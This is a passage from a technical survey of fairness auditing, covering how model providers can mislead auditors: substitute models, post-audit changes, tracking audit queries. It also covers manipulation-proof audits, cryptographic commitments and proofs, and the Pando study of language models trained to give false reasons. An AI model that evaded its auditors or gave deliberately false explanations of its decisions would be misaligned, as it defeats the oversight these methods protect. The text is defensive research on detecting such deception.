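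Bordt and colleagues also argue that explanations become useless once an examiner can query the model. They point out that even checking whether the explanations match the model requires queries, which the examiner could instead use to measure fairness directly on data it chooses. The number of queries needed to check anchors supports this argument, but it is less convincing for counterfactuals. If an untrusted provider returns a counterfactual with a different postcode, the auditor can confirm a responsive pair with two label queries, which may be far fewer than a random search would take. If the counterfactual leaves the postcode unchanged, the auditor learns almost nothing until it has established that no closer one exists. A provider that wants to hide its model's use of postcode will prefer to return counterfactuals that leave it unchanged, so the auditor should expect few useful ones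 from such a provider.

The 2022 paper treats people who pool their decisions and explanations as only slightly more limited than an examiner with query access. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), one of whom also co-wrote the 2022 paper, show that the difference can be enormous. An examiner who can sample inside a region may need a few hundred queries to test an anchor, while a pool of users may need more cases than there are people.

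Bordt and colleagues doubt that even full access would let an examiner verify explanations. An examiner with the source code and training data could rule out manipulation of the explanation software but, they say, would have no "correct" explanation to compare the results with. This is true of attributions when nobody has agreed on a method and a reference population. But once a distance measure is agreed, the model determines how far away the nearest counterfactual is, so there is a correct answer to compare with. If the model is simple enough to search exactly, an examiner with the source code could find the nearest counterfactual without asking the provider.

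## What if the provider answers the audit differently from its users?

If the provider can lie about labels as well as explanations, the auditor may examine a model that no customer deals with. Suppose one lender ignores postcodes and answers the audit truthfully. Another uses postcodes for its customers but answers the auditor with the first lender's model. The auditor receives the same labels from both, so it can't tell them apart, however many queries it makes. Explanations don't help, because the second lender can compute them from the same substitute model. They will match the labels and pass every check from the previous section without describing the model the lender uses for its customers.

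Favourable verdicts lose their value, but a fault the auditor finds is still good evidence, because a provider has no reason to invent one.

### Three ways to mislead an auditor

A provider can run the real model for users and a substitute for the auditor. To detect this, the auditor needs decisions that users received, such as letters collected from the lender's customers, to compare with the audit answers.

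A provider can also answer truthfully and change its model later, possibly for innocent reasons. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of polarization on Facebook in which the algorithm changed without notice while the study was running. The auditor can repeat its old queries, and any different answer shows that the model has changed, provided the deployed model is answering.

Finally, the provider can change its model but keep every answer it gave in the audit, so repeating the old queries won't detect the change. Meta did something similar with its public library of advertisements, according to a 2025 Reuters report that Godinot and colleagues describe. It tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then deleted the advertisements those searches would find, instead of checking advertisers systematically.

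A change of this kind can invalidate the result of the random-pair test. Suppose a lender's model can have any shape and there are 500,000 possible pairs. An audit that finds 299 unresponsive pairs commits the lender to its decisions on those pairs only. The lender could later make all the others responsive, which would raise the model's feature sensitivity to 99.9%.

### Manipulation-proof audits

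*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) proposed a guarantee against changes that stay consistent with the audit. As in the earlier method for a known class of models, the auditor keeps a list of every model that fits the provider's answers. The audit is manipulation-proof with tolerance ε if the auditor's estimate is within ε of the true value for every model on the list. The provider can then switch to any of them without making the estimate wrong by more than ε.

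Suppose a lender has eight applicants. The four in group A have incomes of 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the four in group B have incomes of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The auditor knows that the lender approves everyone at or above some income threshold, so there are nine possible models, from approving everyone to approving nobody. The actual threshold is 3, so the lender approves all of group A and half of group B, a gap of 50 percentage points.

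The auditor queries the applicants with incomes of 6, 4 and 1, and the lender approves the first two. In this sample, the lender approved everyone from group A and half of group B, so the auditor's estimate of 50 points is correct. But thresholds of 2, 3 and 4 all fit the answers, and they give gaps of 25, 50 and 75 points. The lender could raise its threshold to 4 after the audit without contradicting any answer. The audit is therefore manipulation-proof with a tolerance of 25 points but not with a tolerance of 10. If the auditor also queries incomes of 2 and 3, only the actual threshold fits, and the lender can't change the gap.

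This guarantee can require far more queries than an accurate estimate from an honest provider. In an example based on one by Yan and Zhang, the lender always refuses group B and could label the 1,000 people in group A in any way. A random sample of 30 people is enough to estimate the gap within 25 points at 95% confidence. The auditor has to query 500 people for a manipulation-proof estimate with the same tolerance, because each person left out could move the gap by 0.1 points.

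Yan and Zhang describe the best deterministic strategy. For each possible query, the auditor works out how many more queries it would need after the less helpful answer, then picks the query with the smallest number. This calculation is usually impractical, and they prove that even approximating the number of queries is intractable under standard assumptions. In their practical alternative, the auditor guesses a model and chooses queries that would determine the gap if the guess were right. If an answer contradicts the guess, the auditor guesses again.

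### When choosing queries carefully doesn't help

These savings depend on a restricted class of models. In the example with eight applicants, suppose the lender could label them in any of 256 ways. After all five queries, the auditor knows every decision in group B but only one in group A. The lender could refuse or approve any of the other three, so the gap could be anywhere from −25 to 50 points, where a negative gap favours group B.

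Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, turned this observation into a theorem. If the provider can use any labelling, and the auditor has queried a share a of group A and a share b of group B, the distance between the largest and smallest possible gaps is exactly

2 − (a + b).

The provider reaches one extreme by approving every unqueried person in group A and refusing every unqueried person in group B, and it reaches the other by doing the reverse. Only the share of each group that the auditor queries matters, so no strategy for choosing people within a group does better than picking them at random. The auditor would have to query 95% of each group to get a manipulation-proof estimate within 5 points. The theorem also applies when the auditor doesn't know the model class, because the auditor then can't rule out any labelling.

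How the auditor divides queries between the groups still matters. Suppose group A has 900 people and group B has 100. If the auditor spreads 100 queries in proportion, it covers 10% of each group and leaves a range of 1.8. If it uses them all on group B, it leaves a range of 1. "Random sampling" in this result therefore means random sampling within each group, with a well-chosen share of the queries for each.

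Real models can't produce every labelling of a population, but a large model can often fit arbitrary labels on a small set of people and behave normally elsewhere. The 2024 paper argues that random sampling is still the best strategy against such models. Its bound for this case doesn't prove the claim, because it is never positive when the auditor queries the same share of each group, but a direct calculation gives a similar conclusion. Suppose the groups are equal in size, the auditor queries 10% of each, and the provider can fit those answers while separating the remaining people by group with 5% errors. Those errors affect 4.5% of the population and move each extreme by at most 9 points. The range would be 1.8 for a provider that can use any labelling, so it is at least 1.62 here, and careful queries could reduce it by at most 0.18.

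Godinot and colleagues audited linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees on three datasets, with about 500 settings in total. Each audit queried 10% of the data. The audits left more room for later changes when a class of models could fit random labels more easily. On two of the datasets, the most flexible classes left a range close to the maximum of 2. On the two larger datasets, the settings that predicted best left much less room.

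However, a dishonest provider could choose a more flexible class. In most cases, switching lowered the best achievable accuracy by less than one percentage point. That number compares the most accurate model in each class, so it doesn't measure how accurate the unfair model would be after a switch.

### How far the gap can grow after an audit

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much a provider can always increase the gap after an audit with a fixed number of queries. They assume that it can use any labelling consistent with its answers. If the lender favours group A, it can widen the gap by approving people it refused in group A and refusing people it approved in group B. Let N be the total number of such people, m the number of queries and s the size of the larger group. The provider can then increase the gap by at least

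(N − m)/s,

or by zero if m is larger than N.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the lender approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B. It refuses 400 people in group A and approves 450 in group B, so N is 850. After an audit with 100 queries, the lender can widen the gap by at least 75 points, from 15 to 90, even if the auditor knew in advance whom to ask about.

Verma and colleagues' bound, which they call exact for groups of equal size, covers only changes that widen the gap in its existing direction. The lender could also reverse the gap to favour group B. By the 2024 theorem, 100 queries leave a range of 190 points, so one end must be at least 95 points from zero. The gap can therefore grow by at least 80 points, which is more than the 2026 bound gives.

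Unequal groups can make the auditor's task easier. If group A has 1,900 people and group B has 100, with the same approval rates, N is 805 and the bound falls to 37 points. The auditor can come close to this bound by querying everyone in group B, which limits the increase to 40 points.

Verma and colleagues also consider an auditor whose sample must show a gap within a tolerance α of the real one. This makes the sample more representative, but it restricts which people the auditor can include. For groups of equal size and a sample with equal numbers from each, the provider can increase the gap by at least

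(N − (m/2)(1 + t))/s,

where t is the original gap plus α. In the example with 1,000 people per group, a tolerance of 5 points raises the minimum increase from 75 to 79 points.

The more general formula, for samples that needn't be balanced, can give an impossible answer. Suppose a lender approves 95% of group A and 80% of group B, again with 1,000 people in each, and the tolerance is 5 points. According to the formula, the gap can grow by at least 77 points after any permitted audit with 280 queries. But if the auditor queries 140 people from each group, and the approval rates among them are exactly 95% and 80%, the gap can't grow by more than about 73 points.

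Ordinary models gave providers much less freedom in experiments. Verma and colleagues searched for the most biased logistic regressions and small neural networks that still fitted the audit answers, and the changes stayed below the theoretical bounds. On COMPAS, about 50 queries left logistic regression with very little room to change. So an auditor who can be sure the provider will keep using a simple model can still get a useful guarantee.

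### Comparing answers with the auditor's own data

A manipulation-proof audit assumes that the deployed model gave the answers, so it doesn't protect against a provider that answers with a different model. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor that has its own data labeled with the right decisions. The auditor treats the provider's answers as manipulated if they differ from these labels more than an honest model's would.

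The provider must not know what the auditor will compare its answers with. If it does, it can choose answers that are both fair and close enough to the auditor's expectations. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that it can always do this if at least one fair model meets the expectations. They assume such a model exists because otherwise the auditor would already know that the provider was unfair. They also assume that an honest provider's answers always pass the comparison.

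To calculate the chance of detection, they treat the answers to n queries as a point in n dimensions. The auditor accepts any point within distance τ of its own labels, and the nearest perfectly fair point is at distance δ from those labels. The provider makes its answers fair by changing as few as possible. If the auditor's labels are perfectly fair, δ is zero and the auditor never detects the provider, because making the answers fairer can't push them outside the accepted range. If δ is close to τ, detection is almost certain.

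The calculation also assumes that all acceptable honest models are equally likely, which an auditor cannot check. With 400 queries and δ one-tenth of τ, the chance of detection is about 74%. This figure comes from the published formula with one sign corrected, because the formula as printed would give a probability above 1.

In experiments on US census data and photographs of celebrities, a provider could hide a gap of 10 to 20 points between the groups, often nearly all of the original gap. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then set the detection threshold using the best accuracy they could achieve on each task and increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000. The unfairness a provider could hide fell to zero in only one of the four settings, predicting whether a person in a photograph was smiling. This task is easy, so an honest model makes few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict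 threshold. On harder tasks, a provider can pass off its false answers as ordinary errors.

Ajarra and Basu instead limit how often the provider lies. Their auditor can still estimate the gap if the probability of a false answer stays below one half, even when the provider adapts to the auditor's progress. Their result therefore does not cover a provider that freely chooses which answers to falsify.

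### Hiding the audit queries

A provider that recognises the audit queries may need to change very few answers to hide unfairness. Godinot and colleagues calculate that with 400 queries divided equally between two groups, two false answers are enough to hide one percentage point of unfairness. Their 2026 protocol prevents the provider from knowing which answers the auditor will check. The two parties agree on a large set of candidate cases, and the provider labels all of them. The auditor then retrieves the labels of a random subset through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that doesn't reveal which entries someone has read. A retrieval from a database large enough for a million yes-or-no labels took about a millisecond, so this step adds little delay.

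This alone doesn't detect a substitute model, because the provider could use one to label every candidate. The auditor also needs check cases, whose correct answers it already has from another source. Godinot and colleagues suggest using human labels or answers from the provider's public service. The public answers are more useful here because they show how the provider treats users, whereas an honest model can disagree with a human label by making a mistake.

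If the provider changes a share p of the labels, and each of k check cases has a probability q of going unrecognised, the auditor detects the manipulation with probability

1 − (1 − qp)^k.

Godinot and colleagues applied this formula to models trained on real data, assuming that the provider wanted to hide half its gap. The table shows the calculated chance of detection with 50 check cases.

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Provider knows the queries | Hidden queries |
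|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS | Gender | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card defaults | Gender | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech on Twitter | Language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

An auditor is least likely to detect changed labels in the hate speech data, where the initial gap is under one point and the smaller group makes up only 8% of the cases, so a provider needs to change very few.

The table probably makes hiding the queries look much more useful than it is. When the queries are hidden, the provider needs some margin, since a random subset could show a larger gap than the full set of candidates. The published formula gives enough changes to pass with high probability, but fewer may also be enough. In these experiments, the formula required more changes than the provider could make, so the calculation assumed that the provider removed the whole gap instead of half. For race on COMPAS,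 that means changing 156 labels. By the usual normal approximation, changing about 94 would give the provider an 80% chance of passing, and the auditor would detect the manipulation about 75% of the time, compared with 68% when the queries are visible.

Hidden queries could also make later changes riskier for the provider. It wouldn't know which answers it had to preserve, so it would have to keep its decisions the same for every candidate. The auditor would still need a way to query the deployed model later without the provider recognising the audit.

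### Can explanations limit later changes?

A provider that uses a substitute model to answer the audit has to adapt its explanations as well as its labels, but this adds no new difficulty. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues make a similar point about detectors that rely on explanations from the audited model. The provider knows what it has already told the auditor, so it can choose answers that are consistent with it.

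Truthful explanations can help if the provider has to stay consistent with them after the audit, as Godinot and colleagues suggested in 2024. One exact counterfactual reveals a linear model's whole boundary, so a lender that must keep using a linear model can't change anyone's decision without contradicting the explanation.

If the model can have any shape, an explanation fixes its decisions only in the region the explanation covers. Suppose ten anchors with perfect precision each cover a different 5% of each group. Together they fix the decisions for half of each group, which reduces the width of the range of possible gaps from 2 to 1. With 1,000 people in each group, the auditor would need 1,000 label queries for the same reduction.

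The auditor also has to check that the anchors remain true, by sampling cases inside each anchor again and having the deployed model answer them. Repeating the ten original queries isn't enough, because the provider can return the same anchors after changing decisions inside them. A provider that plans to change its model can also choose very small anchors, which may be perfectly true but leave it free to change almost everyone's decision.

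## Can cryptographic and interactive proofs replace trust in the provider?

A provider can use cryptography to prove that its answers came from one fixed model, without revealing the model. If customers also check proofs, the provider can't answer the audit with a different model from the one it serves them. The proofs don't ensure that explanations are informative or that the audit's sample is representative.

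### Committing to a model

The provider starts by running the model's weights and a long random number through a cryptographic function and publishing the short string that comes out, called a commitment. The commitment is hiding, meaning that nobody can learn the weights from it, and binding, meaning that the provider can't find different weights that would produce the same string.

The provider then uses a zero-knowledge proof to prove a statement about the hidden weights. For the example lender, the statement could be "I know weights that match the published string, and with those weights the model refuses an applicant with income 1, debt 1 and postcode 0." An honest lender can always convince the auditor of this, while a dishonest one has a negligible chance of doing so. The auditor learns the decision but nothing else about the weights.

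Software produces the proof by breaking the calculation into additions and multiplications and encoding all the intermediate results as polynomials. Two different polynomials of limited degree agree at only a few points, so a check at one random point will almost certainly expose a false step. The auditor therefore doesn't have to repeat the calculation.

In an audit, the provider first commits to its model. The auditor then submits an input, and the provider returns the decision with a proof that the committed model produced it. A lender could pass the audit by committing to a model that ignores postcodes, while using another model that relies on postcodes for its customers. But if the two models disagreed about a customer, the lender could not prove that customer's decision against the same commitment.

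### Proving an explanation

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) extended this sequence to explanations. It uses LIME, which fits a linear model to the real model's predictions at random points near the applicant, giving closer points more weight. The explanation lists the features with the largest coefficients.

A dishonest provider could run LIME repeatedly and return the most flattering result, so neither party should control the random points that LIME samples. The provider commits to a random number in advance, and the customer sends another with the query. The sum of the two numbers determines the points, and the provider proves that it used those points.

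Fitting the linear model inside a zero-knowledge proof would be slow, so the provider fits it outside and proves only that the result is good enough. To do this, it supplies a second set of numbers, from the dual problem, which gives a lower limit on the error of any fit. If the reported fit's error is close to that limit, no other fit can be much better.

Yadav and colleagues also tried simpler versions of LIME that weight all points equally or draw them uniformly instead of from a bell curve. They tested these versions on neural networks with two layers of 16 hidden units and on forests of five or six trees, trained on three datasets about income and credit. The table gives averages for the version with bell-curve sampling and equal weights, using 300 nearby points. BorderLIME is a variant that first moves to the model's decision boundary.

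| Model | Explanation | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.25 KB |

The provider does nearly all of the computation. It needed a server with 64 processors to reach these times, and the models were tiny by current standards. The networks also lost about one percentage point of accuracy because the proof software requires rounded weights. The proof applies to the rounded network, so a lender would have to use that version for its real decisions too.

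Yadav and colleagues measured fidelity by drawing 1,000 points near each applicant and counting how often the explanation's linear model agreed with the real model. The simpler versions of LIME did about as well as the standard one, although bell-curve sampling had a slight advantage on the dataset with the most features. BorderLIME matched or exceeded LIME's fidelity. Using 5,000 nearby points instead of 300 improved fidelity for all versions.

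### A correct explanation can still be empty

The proof shows that the provider ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but not that LIME's output answers the auditor's question. The example lender's refused applicant has a score of −2. If LIME changes each feature by at most 0.2, the score changes by at most 0.7, so the lender refuses every nearby applicant. Because the labels are identical, the best linear fit is a constant, with a coefficient of zero for every feature, including postcode. This explanation has perfect fidelity and a valid proof, but it reveals nothing about how the lender uses postcodes.

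BorderLIME is meant to prevent this. It moves away from the applicant in a few random directions, one step at a time, until the decision changes. It then runs LIME at the closest such point it found, where both decisions occur nearby. Because the search covers only a few directions, that point is usually not the nearest counterfactual, so the auditor can't use it in the one-query test for linear models.

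The search also needs a step size. In theory, this is the largest distance that changes nobody's decision, but the example lender has applicants arbitrarily close to the boundary, so that distance is zero and the search would never move. In the experiments, Yadav and colleagues tried steps between 0.01 and 0.15 and used the smallest that worked for all 50 test applicants.

A provider could also train its model to produce harmless explanations alongside biased decisions. Yadav and colleagues accept that their system can't prevent this and suggest adding a proof of how the provider trained the model. Proving SHAP values instead of LIME explanations wouldn't help an auditor who wants to know how the model responds to change, because the impossibility theorem for attributions assumes that the attributions are correct.

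A customer can verify a proof of one explanation in a fraction of a second, without the enormous samples that auditors need when explanations cover very small regions. But the proof doesn't establish how often the explanation disagrees with the model in its region, which is what auditors use those samples to measure. The provider would have to prove this fidelity measurement as well.

### Proving a fairness property directly

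In *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), the provider proves a property of the model rather than proving an explanation. For each applicant, the provider gives a distance ε and proves that everyone within ε of the applicant gets the same decision, whatever their protected features. Distance is measured using only the unprotected features.

Suppose postcode is the protected feature and can be 0 or 1. The refused applicant, with income 1 and debt 1, has a score of −2 at postcode 0 and −1.5 at postcode 1. If only income and debt can change, the distance to the boundary is 2/√5, or 0.894, at postcode 0 and 1.5/√5, or 0.671, at postcode 1. The certificate is the smaller distance, which guarantees that the lender refuses everyone whose income and debt are less than 0.671 away from this applicant's, at either postcode.

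A certificate like this is more useful to an auditor than a LIME explanation, because it rules out responsive pairs in a whole region. However, the algorithm in the paper's main text can give a false certificate. It calculates a distance for each value of the protected feature and reports the smallest, without checking that the decision is the same for all values. For an applicant with income 1.9 and debt 1, the distances are 0.089 at postcode 0 and 0.134 at postcode 1, so the algorithm reports 0.089. But the lender refuses this applicant at postcode 0 and approves them at postcode 1, so the correct certificate is zero. A zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the provider had followed the algorithm, so the customer would receive a valid proof even though the certificate was false. The provider could fix this by also proving the decision for each value of the protected feature.

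The method divides the input space into regions where the network is linear, then searches outward from the applicant for the nearest boundary. To reduce the computation the proof needs, it measures the distance to the flat surface that contains each piece of the boundary. That surface is never farther away than the piece itself, so the certificate may understate the true distance.

On German Credit, a certificate took an average of 1.17 minutes to produce and was 43.5 KB. A LIME explanation took the same average time, but the networks on German Credit were smaller, with 6 to 10 hidden units compared with 32. Before deployment, the provider also has to find a point in every linear region. Ten hidden units can create up to 1,024 regions, and 32 could in principle create about 4 billion. Yadav and colleagues say the method may be impractical for very large models.

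The same technique could help check whether a stated counterfactual is the nearest one, which random sampling can't establish when there are many features. If no features are treated as protected, the provider can prove that everyone within some distance gets the original decision. The lender that hid its use of postcodes by stating a counterfactual at a distance of 0.894 could prove this only up to 0.873, so the auditor would know that a closer counterfactual might exist.

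An auditor can bound feature sensitivity across the whole population without explanations or fairness certificates. After the provider commits to a model, the auditor can run the random-pair test with 299 pairs and require a proof of each label. The provider then can't answer with another model or change its untested decisions later without replacing the commitment.

A LIME proof covers 301 predictions, one for the applicant and 300 for the nearby points. Proving 598 labels should therefore take no more work than proving two explanations, or about 2.3 minutes for the networks in the table.

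### Checking a provider's claim about a rate

A regulator may want to know a rate, such as the share of applicants a lender approves. Measuring it takes many evaluations, and each one may involve running an expensive model or paying someone to judge its output. In an interactive proof, the provider does most of these evaluations, and the auditor checks the rate it reports by asking questions that would expose a false claim.

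Couteau and colleagues describe the required accuracy with two limits. The auditor must accept the claimed rate if it differs from the true rate by no more than the smaller limit, and reject it if it differs by more than the larger one. The parameter g is the difference between the two limits. Suppose a lender claims to approve 40% of applicants, and the auditor must accept the claim if it is off by at most 1 percentage point and reject it if it is off by more than 3. Then g is 0.02, and the auditor may either accept or reject a claim that is off by 2 points.

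In the simplest protocol, the auditor collects a random sample and sends it to the provider, which returns a label for every case. The auditor checks that the average label is close to the claim, then evaluates some randomly chosen cases itself. If the claim is false enough to require rejection, the provider must falsify at least a fraction g/4 of the labels to make the average match. The auditor will probably find a false label after a number of checks proportional to 1/g.

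The table compares this with an auditor working alone. It uses the sample size and acceptance threshold that Couteau and colleagues use for a similar protocol, and caps the probability of each kind of wrong verdict at 5%.

| g | Working alone: cases collected and evaluated | With the provider: cases collected | With the provider: cases the auditor evaluates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 738 | 3,506 | 146 |
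| 0.02 | 18,444 | 87,641 | 736 |
| 0.01 | 73,778 | 350,563 | 1,474 |

At g = 0.02, the provider's help reduces the auditor's evaluations by a factor of 25, but the auditor has to collect almost five times as many cases. The protocol is therefore worthwhile only if evaluating a case takes far more resources than collecting one.

Couteau and colleagues prove that, even with an interactive proof, an auditor must collect on the order of 1/g² cases from a real population to distinguish two rates that differ by 2g, except when the rates are close to 0% or 100%. A dishonest provider can behave exactly as if the applicants came from a different population, one in which its claim is true. Only the auditor's own sample can show that the applicants don't come from that population, so the auditor needs about as many cases as it would with sampling alone. This is true even if the auditor knows the entire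 model, because it doesn't know who applies.

Claims that something never happens are the exception. If the provider claims a rate of zero and the auditor must reject any rate above g, the auditor needs only on the order of 1/g cases and no help from the provider. The random-pair test is an example.

The auditor must also have a reliable way to evaluate the cases it checks. If it can get labels only from the provider, the provider can repeat the false ones. Couteau and colleagues assume that the model stays fixed, which excludes a provider that changes it after learning which cases are in the audit. A commitment to the model, together with a proof of each checked label, would meet the requirements for reliable labels and a fixed model.

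When people have to judge the model's outputs, the auditor's judges may honestly disagree with the provider's. The method still works if g is more than twice the average disagreement. For example, if g is 0.05 and the judges give yes-or-no answers, disagreement on 1% of cases reduces g to an effective 0.03, and disagreement on 2.5% removes the guarantee.

### Using a data generator

The auditor does not need to collect a large sample if the audit uses synthetic cases. Both parties can run the data generator on any random seed, so the auditor can specify a large sample in one short message without generating the cases itself.

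In one version of the protocol, the provider evaluates the whole sample and states how many applicants it would approve. It then states the total for each half of the sample, before it knows which half the auditor will examine. The auditor picks a half at random, and they repeat this on the chosen half until a single applicant remains. The auditor generates and evaluates only that applicant. If the original total was wrong by 3% of the sample, each search has at least a 3% chance of exposing the error. The auditor therefore needs on the order of 1/g searches, with one case to evaluate in each. The lower limit of 1/g² no longer applies because the generator defines the population.

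Several auditors can also share one synthetic sample. The parties fix the model, the generator and the questions, then use a future public lottery to choose the seeds. The provider evaluates the sample once, and each auditor makes its own checks. At g = 0.02, a sample accurate for ten questions needs about 134,000 cases, compared with 88,000 for one. The auditors still have to choose their checks in secret, since a provider that could predict them would know which labels it could falsify without being caught.

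The result applies only to the generator's population. If that population matches the real one except for 1% of people, every overall rate is correct to within 1 percentage point. But the error can be much larger within a small group. If a group makes up 5% of the generated population and all the mismatched people belong to it, they are a fifth of the group, and its approval rate could be off by 20 points, which would distort the demographic parity gap. Couteau and colleagues don't provide a way to prove that a generator is accurate, and note that doing so may itself require a large sample of real people.

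Zero-knowledge proofs don't stop a provider from choosing a dataset on which its committed model happens to have no parity gap and then proving that result. To prevent this, the auditor has to choose the cases, or the parties have to agree on a random selection that the provider can't influence.

### Does every customer get the committed model?

A commitment protects only decisions that someone checks against it. A lender could give the auditor valid proofs but send its customers unproven decisions from another model. It could also give the auditor and the customers different commitments, so everyone needs to use the same public commitment. Yadav and colleagues propose that the provider commit to the model before deploying it, but they leave out the implementation of commitments.

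Not every customer has to check. If a lender sends false decisions to 1,000 customers and each has a 1% chance of checking, the probability that at least one will notice is above 99.99%. But the lender must be unable to predict who will check, so it would have to provide a proof with every decision.

Even then, a proof shows only what the committed model decides for a particular input. If the lender enters an applicant's income as 1.5 instead of 1.9, it can give a valid proof of the wrong decision. Customers therefore have to confirm that the proof refers to their own data. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) addresses a related risk by having customers give the verifier commitments to their queries, so the provider can't alter its records before an audit.

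The lender can also use postcodes outside the committed model. It might calculate a "local risk" number from each postcode and feed it to the model as an ordinary feature, or let staff overrule approvals in certain districts. An audit that changed only the model's postcode input would find no effect on the output, and every proof would be valid. To rule this out, the commitment and proofs would have to cover everything the lender does between receiving an application and sending its decision, and the lender would have to make a new commitment whenever that process changed.

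## Does the comparison hold for language models?

The models in the earlier results turn a fixed list of features into a decision. Suppose a lender instead gives each applicant's letter to a language model, which replies "granted" or "refused" and adds a reason. An auditor can still query this model and count its decisions, but must allow for open-ended inputs, random outputs and reasons the model wrote itself.

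On a form, the auditor can change only the postcode. A letter might also mention a street or school in the same district, so the auditor has to decide which words count as the postcode. There is also no agreed way to measure the distance between two letters, so "the nearest counterfactual" has no fixed meaning. The auditor can avoid both problems by running the random-pair test on a template with a gap for the postcode, but the verdict then covers only letters that follow the template.

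Language models usually pick each word at random, with probabilities computed from the text so far, so the same letter can get different decisions. If the lender's model grants a loan with probability 0.9 at either postcode, the two letters in a pair get different decisions 18% of the time even though the postcode has no effect, so one responsive pair no longer proves sensitivity. Unless the provider turns the randomness off for everyone, the auditor has to compare approval rates. With 30 replies to each version of a letter, the auditor can use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate the change in the rate to within about 35 percentage points at 95% confidence. Getting within 5 points takes 1,476 replies to each version.

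The reasons are a bigger problem because a language model writes them as it writes any other text, and nothing in that process makes them match whatever produced the decision. By contrast, a decision path records the tests that a tree ran, and SHAP values are calculated from the model's outputs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) says these self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It also cites evidence that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate, so an auditor who asks for reasons may be testing different behaviour from what customers see.

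The earlier theorems on saving queries assumed that the provider returns true explanations. With a language model, even an honest provider can't promise that, because it doesn't know whether the reasons the model gives are true. The auditor can test a reason like "we refuse everyone with an income below 2" in the same way as an anchor, by submitting applicants it covers, but it can hardly test "the application was weak overall". Reasons are also less informative when the output is longer than a label. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that an explanation of a summary can usually only narrow down what the model would write about another text.

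### Planted rules with true and false reasons

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's reasons help an auditor when they are true, false or missing. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to answer yes or no according to random decision trees. Each input describes a car to buy, a film to watch or a request that might violate a policy, using ten fields such as colour and price. Each tree uses one to four of them.

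A third of the models learned only the answers. Another third also learned to give the true reason, for instance that oversight was low and the risk was above 70. The rest learned to give the right answer with a false reason, taken from a second tree that shared no fields with the real one.

The auditor sees a model's answers to 10 random inputs and has to predict its answers to 90 others. GPT-5.1 plays the auditor and writes a rule that fits the evidence, then GPT-4.1 applies the rule. In some runs the auditor also gets the model's reasons, and in others it gets the output of a tool that examines the model's internal calculations.

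Before reporting the results, Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much such a tool can help. Let D be the ten inputs with their answers, V the model's stated reasons and W the tool's output. X is a new input and Y is the model's answer to it. Acc\*(D, V) is the highest accuracy that any method could achieve when predicting Y from D, V and X, and Acc\*(D, V, W) is the same with the tool added. Then

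0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much W reveals about the answer to someone who already has D, V and X. The unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. If the tool reveals 0.01 nats, it can raise accuracy by at most √0.005, or about 7 percentage points.

The gain can't be negative because the auditor can ignore the tool. It also has an upper limit. The best method always predicts the more likely answer, so its accuracy depends on how far the probability of a "yes" is from one half. The tool can therefore raise accuracy by at most the average amount it shifts this probability. Pinsker's inequality limits that average shift in terms of the information the tool provides.

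If the stated reasons reveal the whole rule, the auditor can work out Y from V and X, so the tool adds nothing. The proof doesn't require W to come from inside the model, so it also shows that adding stated reasons to labels gains at most √(½ · I(Y; V | D, X)).

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for each type of model. The 90% confidence intervals are about 2 points either way.

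| What the auditor uses | Models that give no reasons | Models that give true reasons | Models that give false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten labels | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Labels and stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Labels and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Labels and RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Labels and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Labels and a search over trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

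Gradients here measure how strongly each input word affects the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". RelP, or relevance patching, is a more refined version of the same idea. Circuit tracing is an attempt to follow the calculation through the network.

True reasons improved the predictions by 8.8 points over labels alone, more than any internal tool did. False reasons made them about 2 points worse. An ideal auditor would never do worse with extra information, and could have learned from these false reasons, since they never mention a field the model uses. But they partly misled GPT-5.1, which named fields from the false rule 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance.

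The search over trees samples decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten labels and predicts by majority vote, without using reasons or internal access. It came within about 3 points of RelP for all three types of model, so knowing the class of rule helped nearly as much as access to the model's internals. An auditor of a real language model rarely knows the class of rule.

Even with true reasons, the auditor got almost a fifth of its predictions wrong. Each reason describes one path through the tree, and a tree that uses four fields has 16 paths, so ten random inputs miss about half of them. The auditor also saw only the first ten tokens of each reason (a token is a word or part of a word). An auditor that chose its own inputs could search for the missing paths, as in the earlier audits of decision trees, but Zhong and colleagues tested only random inputs.

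The internal tools look more useful if the auditor only wants to know which fields a model uses. Zhong and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which falls when the auditor misses a relevant field or names an irrelevant one. For models that gave no reasons, RelP raised the score from 61.6% to 78.4%. False reasons lowered it from 64.2% to 56.2%, so an auditor who trusted them would have been worse at telling whether a model used a field such as the postcode.

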